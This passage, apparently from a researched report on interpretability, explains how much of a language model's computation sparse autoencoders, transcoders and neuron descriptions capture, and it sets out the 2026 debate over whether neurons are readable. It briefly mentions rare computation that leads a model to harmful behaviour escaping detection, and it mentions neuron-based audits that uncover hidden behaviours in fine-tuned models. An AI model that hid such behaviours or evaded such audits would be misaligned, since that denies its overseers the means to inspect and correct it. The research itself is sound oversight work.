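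SAEs for large models usually leave out more. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SAEs Anthropic trained on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 explained at least 65% of the variance. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports about 70–80% for cross-layer transcoders on two small open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a normalised squared error of about 0.16 for its SAEs. These figures come from different models, layers and tools, so they don't show whether the field is improving.

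A high score can also be misleading. In the middle layers of many models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values on certain tokens, mainly to attract attention to those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70–99.9% of the variance in these layers can lie along a single direction. An SAE reproduces this direction almost perfectly, which gives it a good score however badly it does on everything else. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the error along it is negligible, then

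FVU outside that direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w).

Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance for Qwen-2.5-7B but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, SAEs with 64 active features left 12–33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained. They then trained new SAEs with the main direction removed and added it back afterwards. This cut the error outside that direction by a third for Qwen, but by less than 5% for the other models.

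The problem affects some published SAEs much more than others. For Gemma Scope 2, a set that Google released for its open Gemma models, the typical FVU roughly doubles when Delisle and Tan exclude the main direction. For the original Gemma Scope and for Llama Scope, it rises by only 2–5%.

### The cost of using the reconstruction

Variance treats every part of an activation alike, whether or not the model uses it. To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers run the model with x′ in place of x and see how much worse it gets at predicting text. They measure this by the loss, which is lower when the model gives the correct next token a higher probability. The usual score compares the damage with what happens when they replace the activation with zeros:

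loss recovered = 1 − (loss with x′ − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss).

If the normal loss is 2.0, the loss with the reconstruction is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12, the SAE recovers 98% of the loss. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that even a very poor reconstruction scores well.

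OpenAI researchers trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 16 million features on GPT-4. By the usual score, it recovered 98.2% of the loss. The researchers also suggested asking how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions inserted. This would take only 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* gave this as a reason to think that the SAE did not capture all of the model's behaviour.

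Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a large gap in compute can mean a small gap in loss. For example, if loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, a model with a tenth of the compute would have a loss only 12% higher. The result therefore doesn't mean that the SAE captured a tenth of what GPT-4 does. But the test was fairly easy, because the SAE replaced the stream at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the network. The rest of GPT-4 ran as usual, including all the layers that had produced the activation.

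A harder test is to replace components throughout the model and see whether it still works. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) distinguishes reconstruction, how closely a transcoder matches an MLP block's output, from replacement, how closely the whole substitute model matches the original. Researchers test replacement by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities and measuring how often both models give the same token the highest probability. Good reconstruction does not guarantee good replacement, because small errors in each layer can add up.

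### What is in the reconstruction error

Gao and colleagues found signs that enlarging an SAE might never remove all of its error. The error fell smoothly as they trained larger SAEs, but a curve that levelled off above zero fitted the results much better than one that fell towards zero. If the missing part consisted only of features that the SAE had no room for, a large enough dictionary would capture it. The researchers suggested that activations might also contain some structure other than sparse features, or even noise.

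Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) made the first systematic study of this remainder in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They used 329 SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which cover two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. They ran the models on ordinary text, collected about 247,000 activations and calculated the error, x − x′, for each. To find out whether a linear function of the activation could predict the error, they fitted one on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest.

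Depending on the SAE, the linear function accounted for 15–72% of the variation in the error vector, which Engels and colleagues summarise as about half. A linear function predicted the squared length of the error better, accounting for 70–95% of its variation, which they summarise as over 90%. Simpler information, such as the token the model was reading or the length of the activation vector, gave much worse predictions except in the first few layers.

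Missing features would produce errors like these. Suppose the dictionary lacks one feature, whose arrow is perpendicular to all the others. When the feature is active at strength s, the SAE leaves out s times that arrow. Since s is the dot product of the activation with the arrow, a linear function of the activation predicts the error exactly. The squared length of the error is s², which is not usually a linear function of s. But if the feature has the same strength whenever it is active, s² is a fixed multiple of s, and a linear function can predict the squared length too.

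Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different sizes. They could predict a larger SAE's squared error on each token well by multiplying a small SAE's squared error on that token by a single constant. Larger SAEs made smaller errors overall, but they did badly on mostly the same tokens in the same contexts.

The part of the error that the linear function could not predict, which they call nonlinear error, behaved differently. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of active features did not change. All of the improvement came from the predictable part. In other layers, the nonlinear error shrank somewhat. The researchers tried several ways to find out what it was:

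- They trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its features were slightly harder to interpret.
- They kept the dictionary but used a better method to choose the strength of each feature. This cut the total error by 3–5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged.
- They tried to predict the error from the outputs of SAEs on earlier components. This accounted for at most about 10% of the total error.

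Their proposed explanation divides the error into three sources:

error = features missing from the dictionary + dense structure + mistakes by the SAE.

Engels and colleagues think that the linear part of the error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, which is anything in the activation that a short list of features can't express. They think the nonlinear part consists mostly of the SAE's own mistakes. They tested the method on artificial activations with known amounts of added noise, and it recovered those amounts well. It did not work on a simpler kind of artificial data built from random directions.

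If they are right, much of the remainder is not exotic. But predicting the error doesn't explain it, because the linear function copies the missing part from the original activation without showing what that part represents. Both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so the nonlinear part can't be dismissed as harmless noise. Shi and colleagues also explain that "about half" is an average over the entries of the stream, which have different variances, so it need not equal half of the total error.

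For one layer of the larger Gemma model, Shi and colleagues give the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries with n features:

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317).

The formula gives about 31% unexplained for 16,000 features, 22% for a million, and 19% for a billion. The last figure is an extrapolation far beyond the dictionary sizes that the researchers measured. Even if the curve holds, the limit applies to this way of building SAEs, not necessarily to other methods.

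Later work supports the idea that many of the missing pieces are ordinary features. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) trained SAEs for the same Gemma models only on medical questions and answers, using about 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained roughly 15–20% more of the variance than the general-purpose ones from Gemma Scope, and less of their error was linearly predictable, probably because a dictionary that covers only medicine has room for rarer medical features. However, some of the error was still nonlinear, and covering everything a model can do in this way would take a great many dictionaries.

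Delisle and Tan's finding about dominant directions barely changes the 2024 results, because Engels and colleagues used the two sets of SAEs that the finding hardly affects.

### Paths and prompts

An SAE's error concerns one place in the model. With an attribution graph, researchers can use two scores to measure how much of the whole route from the prompt to the output passes through uninterpretable error nodes. Completeness is the share of a node's input that comes, on average, from features or tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight for nodes that influence the output more. The replacement score is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that never pass through an error node.

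The replacement score is stricter, because one error node anywhere spoils a path. Shi and colleagues cite Anthropic's results for an 18-layer research model, where the researchers compared a cross-layer transcoder with a set of separate transcoders for each layer:

| | Completeness | Average path length | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate transcoders | 0.78 | 3.7 steps | 0.37 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 2.3 steps | 0.61 |

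A rough calculation explains most of the difference in the last column. If each step has a 78% chance of avoiding an error node, a path of 3.7 steps has a chance of 0.78^3.7, or about 0.40. For the cross-layer transcoder, at 80% and 2.3 steps, the chance is about 0.60. It does better mainly because its paths are shorter, since it is only slightly more accurate at each step. Shorter paths would be an advantage if the model itself took fewer steps, but a transcoder that wrongly replaced a chain of steps with a single step would also get a higher score.

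More recent transcoders score higher. *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, though both models are far smaller than commercial ones. Even a perfect score would leave the attention patterns unexplained, because the graphs take them as given.

A good score doesn't guarantee that a person will learn anything from the graph. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. This was their own judgment, which they said was hard to quantify. They had also chosen which prompts to study, so the figure doesn't mean that the graphs give insight into a quarter of everything the model does. Even in the successful cases, they thought they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

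When a graph shows nothing of interest, it can be hard to know why. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned rhyming words in about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Claude might not have planned ahead, or it might have planned a word for which their transcoder had no feature.

### How many concepts researchers have found

Another way to judge progress is to count features. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If Sonnet contains a billion, Anthropic had found about 3% of them.

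Both numbers are uncertain. Amodei stated the billion as his belief and gave no calculation. The 30 million may be too high, since Gao and colleagues report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in an SAE trained by Anthropic were "alive", meaning active at least once in 10 million tokens. One concept can also take up several entries, for example when a large SAE splits a feature into narrower versions.

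Researchers can check an SAE against a small set of known concepts without guessing how many concepts the model represents in total. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but O'Neill and colleagues recount that Anthropic's researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest SAE. The model clearly had information about the other boroughs that the SAE didn't represent as separate features.

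Shi and colleagues describe a study of a transformer trained on records of chess games, where researchers knew which properties of the board the model should track. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 for how well their individual features identified these properties. Probes trained on the same activations scored 0.98, so the activations contained the information, but the SAEs failed to isolate much of it.

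A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reproduce most of an activation without finding the features that produced it. Researchers can test for this by creating artificial activations from features they choose, so they know all the right answers. Korznikov and colleagues did this with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, in an experiment that Shi and colleagues also describe. Two common types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only three of the features. A third type matched 99.9% of them.

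### Why there is no agreed percentage

The published figures have different denominators:

| What researchers counted | Result | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | At least 65% | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| Variance explained outside the main direction | 67–88% | Several open models |
| Loss recovered, compared with zeros | 98.2% | GPT-4 |
| Equivalent training compute | 10% | GPT-4 |
| Paths without error nodes | 61% | Anthropic's 18-layer model |
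| Paths without error nodes | About 80% | GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B |
| Prompts with satisfying insight | About 25% | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| London boroughs with a feature | About 60% | Claude 3 Sonnet |
| All concepts with a feature | About 3%, if there are a billion | Claude 3 Sonnet |

The two figures for GPT-4 describe the same SAE in the same experiment. No formula converts one row into another, and Shi and colleagues warn that the rows are not different estimates of the same unexplained fraction. The commercial models in the table all date from 2024 or earlier.

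Researchers also cannot settle the matter by choosing one measure and trying to reach 100%. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely large SAE with a separate feature for every possible activation. Only one feature would be active at a time, and the reconstruction would be perfect, explaining all of the variance. But the SAE would amount to a list of everything the model had ever computed, and researchers could not learn from it how the model works.

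Real SAEs have a milder version of this problem, because an activation counts as explained once the SAE reproduces it, even if nobody knows what the features mean. OpenAI said that many of its GPT-4 features were still hard to interpret and that some activated with no clear pattern. To calculate a true "percentage understood", researchers would need settled definitions of "feature" and "understanding", which the field still lacks, and an agreed way to weigh how much each feature matters.

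### Why a small remainder can matter

Even an FVU close to zero would not prove that the missing part is unimportant, because the parts of an activation with the most variance are not always the ones that influence the output most. Shi and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's research on the J-lens. The researchers split the directions that represent various concepts in Claude into two parts each. One part was a combination of up to 16 of the directions that the lens assigns to words, and it held only 6–7% of the variance. When they replaced this part with the corresponding part of another concept, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with only 5% when they replaced the rest, which held more than 90% of the variance.

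The experiment shows that a tool could reproduce over 90% of the variance in such a direction and still lose most of the direction's effect on the answer. It did not test whether SAEs miss the influential part. Conversely, in another study that Shi and colleagues describe, an SAE devoted 593 features to the direction with the most variance, although altering that direction had no effect on the model's behaviour after the first token.

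These scores are also all averages, so they can hide rare failures. Suppose an SAE works perfectly except on one token in a million, where it reproduces only the average activation. If the activation there is of ordinary size, the failure adds about 0.0001 percentage points to the FVU. No researcher would notice that change, yet the computation at that token could be what leads the model to do something harmful. Lindsey and colleagues saw a "very significant likelihood" that their method would miss computation that matters for safety.

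## Are individual neurons easier to read than researchers had thought?

Reconstruction error arises because researchers study an approximation of the model. They could avoid it by describing the model's own neurons, which do the calculating in the MLP blocks. The field started out this way, but most researchers had given it up by 2023. In 2026, researchers at Transluce, Goodfire and Anthropic reported that neurons are much easier to read than the earlier results suggested. Their critics mostly reply that researchers can read neurons and still be far from understanding the model.

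### Why researchers gave up on neurons

Measurements from 2023 suggested that few neurons were interpretable. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model, a rater used a rubric to score neurons out of 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, recalls both figures in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Goodfire, where he now works, published the essay in October 2026.

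Anthropic concluded in 2023 that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) give two more reasons for the move. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from one layer to the next, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. Facts also seemed to be spread over many neurons, which would make it impossible to find a fact by looking at only a few.

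### A circuit of 200 neurons

In the first of the 2026 studies, in January, Arora and colleagues examined how many neurons a single behaviour needs. They tested subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, one of Meta's open models. Given "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should continue with "does" rather than "do", although the nearest noun is plural. The score is the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit of the wrong one.

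To find a circuit, the researchers rank neurons by their estimated effect on this score and keep the top ones. They then hold every other neuron at its average value and calculate

faithfulness = (score with circuit only − score with no circuit) / (normal score − score with no circuit),

where "no circuit" means that all the neurons are at their averages. If the normal score is 4.5, the score with no circuit is 0.5 and the circuit alone scores 4.3, the faithfulness is 3.8/4, or 0.95. They also run the reverse test, in which they hold only the circuit at its average. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the score should fall to about 0.5.

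Circuits of about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. That is a tiny fraction of the total, since Llama 3.1 8B has roughly 459,000 neurons and the study counts each one separately at every token. Circuits built from SAE features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse, and Arora and colleagues trace this to two choices. First, researchers had often counted the entries of the MLP block's output as neurons, although each entry is a sum over all the block's neurons. Using the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives each activation a role of its own, whereas the entries of the output are just coordinates.

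The other choice was how to estimate each neuron's effect. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the score's sensitivity to a neuron at several points between two inputs, but its estimates are noisy in deep models. The new method, RelP, needs only one calculation. It treats the model as linear by freezing its non-linear parts at their values for the given input. The researchers used this simplified model only to choose the neurons, then tested the resulting circuits on the original model.

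They also repeated the Dallas experiment with neurons instead of transcoder features. They found small groups of neurons that handled individual steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by altering these neurons.

However, a small circuit can still be hard to read. The agreement experiment showed that few neurons matter to the choice between two verb forms, but it did not test whether a person could explain what each of those 200 neurons does.

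### Neurons with two poles

Cammarata's essay is about readability. Its main figures come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and they count "poles" instead of neurons. To see why, we need a slightly more complicated neuron than the one with a ReLU. In Qwen and Llama models, each neuron has two sets of input weights, g and u, and computes

activation = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z).

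Here h is the (rescaled) residual stream. SiLU(z) is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large, so the first factor works as a gate. If g·h is 4, the gate is about 3.9. If u·h is 2, the activation is then about 7.9, and the neuron adds its fixed vector to the stream. If u·h is −2, the activation is about −7.9, and the neuron subtracts the vector. These are the neuron's positive and negative poles, and quite different inputs can activate them.

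In preliminary audits, Cammarata and colleagues estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and they did not yet understand about 2–4%. They found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters. If a neuron's two poles were independent, the 90% figure would imply that about 81% of neurons have one main job at each pole, though the two jobs may differ.

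The figures also depend on judgment. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Whether this counts as one job or several depends on how weak an activation researchers choose to ignore. An automated tool that looked only at the preceding text also reported apparently unrelated jobs for this neuron, but the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come. Cammarata says the single score is a rough guide, which he kept because early readers wanted a number. When he looked more closely at small samples and counted only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

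### The case against superposition

Cammarata's larger claim is that neurons end up detecting several things because each starts with one and adds related ones during training, which he calls recursive generalization. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might well call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. The superposition hypothesis instead holds that a network that runs out of neurons combines features simply because they don't interfere with each other, so the combinations are arbitrary.

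Hindsight is a risk here, because a person can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps. Watching the neuron during training is a good safeguard, since it shows whether the intermediate step came in between. Cammarata has done this and says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

Cammarata's most detailed evidence comes from InceptionV1, the image-recognition network in which he, Olah and colleagues had described polysemantic neurons in 2020. At the time, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata has now retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, with architectural improvements originally developed to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easily interpretable.

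He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, neurons in the smaller networks should each respond to more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one might have separate neurons for specific cars.

Cammarata also withdraws two well-known examples. The 2020 paper *Zoom In* described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as though stored there for later layers to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published another circuit of this kind.

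The other example is the neuron that responded to both cats and cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, states that the researcher now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape shared by both. This contradicts the 2020 paper, whose authors had checked for a shared property and found none. One way to settle the disagreement would be to test whether the neuron responds to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars.

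All this is strong evidence that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. It is weaker evidence about language models, which have to handle far more rare and miscellaneous facts. It also doesn't overturn *Toy Models of Superposition*, where small networks learned to overlap their features when those features were rare. Even if every neuron in a transformer had exactly one function, the neurons' output vectors would still overlap in the residual stream, which has far fewer entries than there are neurons.

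### Testing the descriptions

A neuron can look readable to someone who has seen a few good examples, so a description of it needs to be tested. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports several such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in this model contains many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

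They first tested how many neurons matter at a time. For each run of the model, they switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. The strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range, had most of the influence on later computation.

Still, if loss were proportional to compute to the power −0.05, as in the earlier illustration with GPT-4, a model with 2.9% more loss would be equivalent to one trained with a little over half the compute. The 2.9% figure is also an average, like the scores for SAEs, so it can hide rare failures.

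Next, Tigges and colleagues looked at what each neuron does in different contexts. They traced which earlier neurons drove it and which later ones used its output, and grouped similar patterns into "modes". Most neurons had either a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the others. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare mode for tornadoes. They accept, though, that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

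Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model read the description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token, for strong activations. Putting these estimates in place of the switched-off neuron repaired 73% of the damage that the method could have repaired at best.
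- **Writing new text.** A model used the description to write passages that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest because random text seldom mentions Colorado, so even a vague description can rule most of it out. An accuracy of 95% also means less when a neuron rarely fires. Suppose it fires in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 5,000, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron.

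Simulation is a harder test because the model must predict how strongly the neuron activates at each token. The 73% is a share of the loss increase that the best possible simulation could remove, not of the whole increase. If switching off a neuron raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible simulation would remove 8 of them, a simulation based on the description would remove about 5.8. The writing test shows that a description captures something that drives the neuron, though other inputs may drive it too.

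The results may also depend on what the model is reading. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The post recommends tests on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, glitch tokens (which make models behave strangely) and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. It also proposes, as a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The description "Colorado" may not meet this standard for a passage about Denver, since the reader can already see what the passage is about.

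### Looking at what a neuron adds

All these descriptions are based mainly on what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. They read the neuron's fixed vector with the J-lens, which translates a direction in the stream into words the model is disposed to produce.

One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. Judged by its inputs, it looks like a typical polysemantic neuron, because the two prompts have unrelated subjects. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

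Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure is a share of cases, while Cammarata's 90% is a share of poles. The J-lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, so the method could miss a second contribution that doesn't fit in one.

They also tested the two other reasons for abandoning neurons. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Facts were indeed distributed across neurons, since the researchers usually had to change many neurons to make the model get one fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still see how the model recalled it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons can also help an auditor find hidden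 behaviours in fine-tuned models.

These findings support Goodfire's using a different method, and they come from outside the company, which matters because Goodfire has a commercial interest in the subject. However, both sets of findings are about individual neurons, and a larger model has more neurons to explain.

### Larger models use more neurons at once

At the end of November, a group that posts as inneratom-ai repeated the test of switching off weak activations on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters (*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, 2026). The group allowed loss to rise by the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token. Seventeen models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models.

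In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share that the model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest. That looks like progress towards simplicity, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million. The number that the model needed on each token therefore rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The same happened in all four dense families:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
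|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Part of the increase may come from the rule, because larger models usually start with a lower loss, so the allowed 2.9% rise is smaller in absolute terms. But that is unlikely to account for a 20-fold increase.

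Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons because their requirement was much weaker. Their circuits had to preserve the difference between two verb forms, while inneratom-ai required the model to keep predicting ordinary text almost as well as before. A researcher may have to read a few hundred neurons to learn why a model wrote "does" instead of "do", but hundreds of thousands to account for nearly everything that affects the model's predictions at that token.

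The study also qualifies Goodfire's figure of about 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, but left intact a shared expert that is active on every token. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai calculate that the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. When they ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked selective partly because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this for Goodfire's model, where the router's choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

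### Can 90% and 0.01% both be right?

Landymore (2026), in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised Cammarata's essay and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". OpenAI was not neutral, since The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership.

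Other researchers were much less impressed. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch that left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work. He also objected that the essay gave the public an unrealistic idea of the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture.

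These responses date from October, before the November studies. The tests by Tigges and colleagues partly address Potts's complaint about a hunch, since they measure how well descriptions predict a neuron's activations instead of relying on chosen examples. They do much less to address Hilton and Nanda, whose comments were about how much readable neurons help. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026) reports that Nanda thinks the essay uses the word "readable" too broadly.

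Nanda's position also fits an earlier change of strategy. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving specific practical problems. For researchers with that aim, cleaner neurons are useful only if they help solve such problems.

The 90% and 0.01% figures are percentages of different things. Cammarata counted poles with one main job, while Hilton estimated how much of the model's inner workings people understand, which there is no agreed way to measure. In a hypothetical model with a million neurons and a million distinct behaviours, researchers might have accurate descriptions of 900,000 neurons (90%) but know the full mechanism of only 50 behaviours (0.005%).

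The descriptions don't add up to mechanisms because what a network does depends on how its neurons combine. Suppose neuron A has an activation of 1 when a text mentions Texas, and neuron B has an activation of 1 when it mentions a capital. A later neuron adds the two, subtracts a constant and applies ReLU. The constant is 1.5 in one network and 0.5 in another:

| Text mentions | Later neuron, constant 1.5 | Later neuron, constant 0.5 |
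|---|---|---|
| Texas only | 0 | 0.5 |
| A capital only | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1.5 |

In both networks, the later neuron fires most strongly when the text mentions Texas and a capital, so a researcher who looks at the strongest examples would probably label it "capital of Texas" in both. If the neuron promotes "Austin", the first network does so only when that makes sense, but the second also does so, more weakly, whenever a text mentions Texas or any other state's capital. All three neurons in each network have simple descriptions, but a researcher would also have to know the constant to tell which network will make mistakes.

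The largest Gemma 3 model has almost 900 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and in each pair the earlier neuron can influence the later one through the residual stream. Errors in neuron descriptions accumulate. If each description has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right for a circuit of 20 neurons is only about 12%. A few mistakes may not spoil a rough account of what the circuit does, but they matter a good deal to someone who wants to rule out a behaviour. Neuron descriptions also cover only the MLP blocks, so they leave out what determines which information the attention heads move.

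ARC, Hilton's own organisation, has studied a small network with 432 weights. Researchers could interpret five of its 16 neurons but still had not explained its accuracy. If Hilton was applying anything like ARC's strict standard, which requires calculating that accuracy from the weights, interpreting neurons would hardly raise the percentage.

Better descriptions make the remaining work easier. Researchers who start with readable neurons don't have to train a second network, and they can trace a circuit without uninterpretable error nodes. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure with their own labeling study. Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, and says that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

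## What kinds of computation might current tools miss?

The figures for unexplained variance show how much the tools leave out, but not what it consists of. Much of it may be ordinary features that nobody has found yet. Some of it may be computation that the tools are bad at showing, because each tool depends on assumptions about how a model stores and processes information. These assumptions can fail in several ways, and the evidence for some of them is much better than for others:

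| Kind of computation | Assumption it breaks | Where researchers have seen it |
|---|---|---|
| Features that are curves or surfaces | Each feature is a single direction | Language models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Information coded by size | A feature's size shows only how strong it is | Small recurrent networks |
| The choice of where attention looks | Attention patterns need no explanation | All transformers, with partial explanations since 2025 |
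| Work shared by many weak components | A few components do nearly all the work | Language models |
| Computation in superposition | Each neuron works on one calculation | Small trained networks; only proposed for language models |
| Backup components | Removing a component shows what it did | Language models |
| Very rare mechanisms | A dictionary's training data contains enough examples | Inferred from what language models know |

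### Curved features

A sparse autoencoder gives each feature one direction and one strength. This works well for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, which can be more or less relevant to a text. But the days of the week form a cycle. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B arrange such concepts in a circle.

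If Monday is day 0 and Sunday is day 6, day d sits at the point

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)),

and neighbouring days are about 51.4 degrees apart. A model could add days by rotating the point. Friday is day 4, at 205.7 degrees, and five days are another 257.1 degrees. The total, 462.9 degrees, is one full turn plus 102.9 degrees, which is the position of day 2. In whole numbers, 4 + 5 = 9, which is 2 modulo 7 (the remainder after dividing by 7), so the answer is Wednesday.

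A single direction can't represent the circle of weekdays. Along Monday's direction, Monday has a value of 1, but Tuesday and Sunday both have 0.62, and Thursday and Friday both have −0.90. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or never occur together. By this definition, the circle's two coordinates belong to one feature, while latitude and longitude could count as two.

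The researchers tested whether the models use the circle by moving a day's point to another day's position and setting the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this had almost the same effect on the answer as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 has the circle too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, so finding such a shape in a model doesn't show that the model can calculate with it.

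Even a model that gets the answer right may not do the sum on that circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B first adds in ordinary base 10 and then converts the result. With Monday as 1, Friday plus five days is 5 + 5 = 10, which the model then converts to Wednesday. The clearest evidence comes from patching. When the researchers moved the result of "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt, the model tended to answer 14 or, oddly, 114. Across all the month prompts, it gave the predicted sum (or that sum plus 100) over 60% of the time and never named a month. Conversely, moving the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months tended to produce "February".

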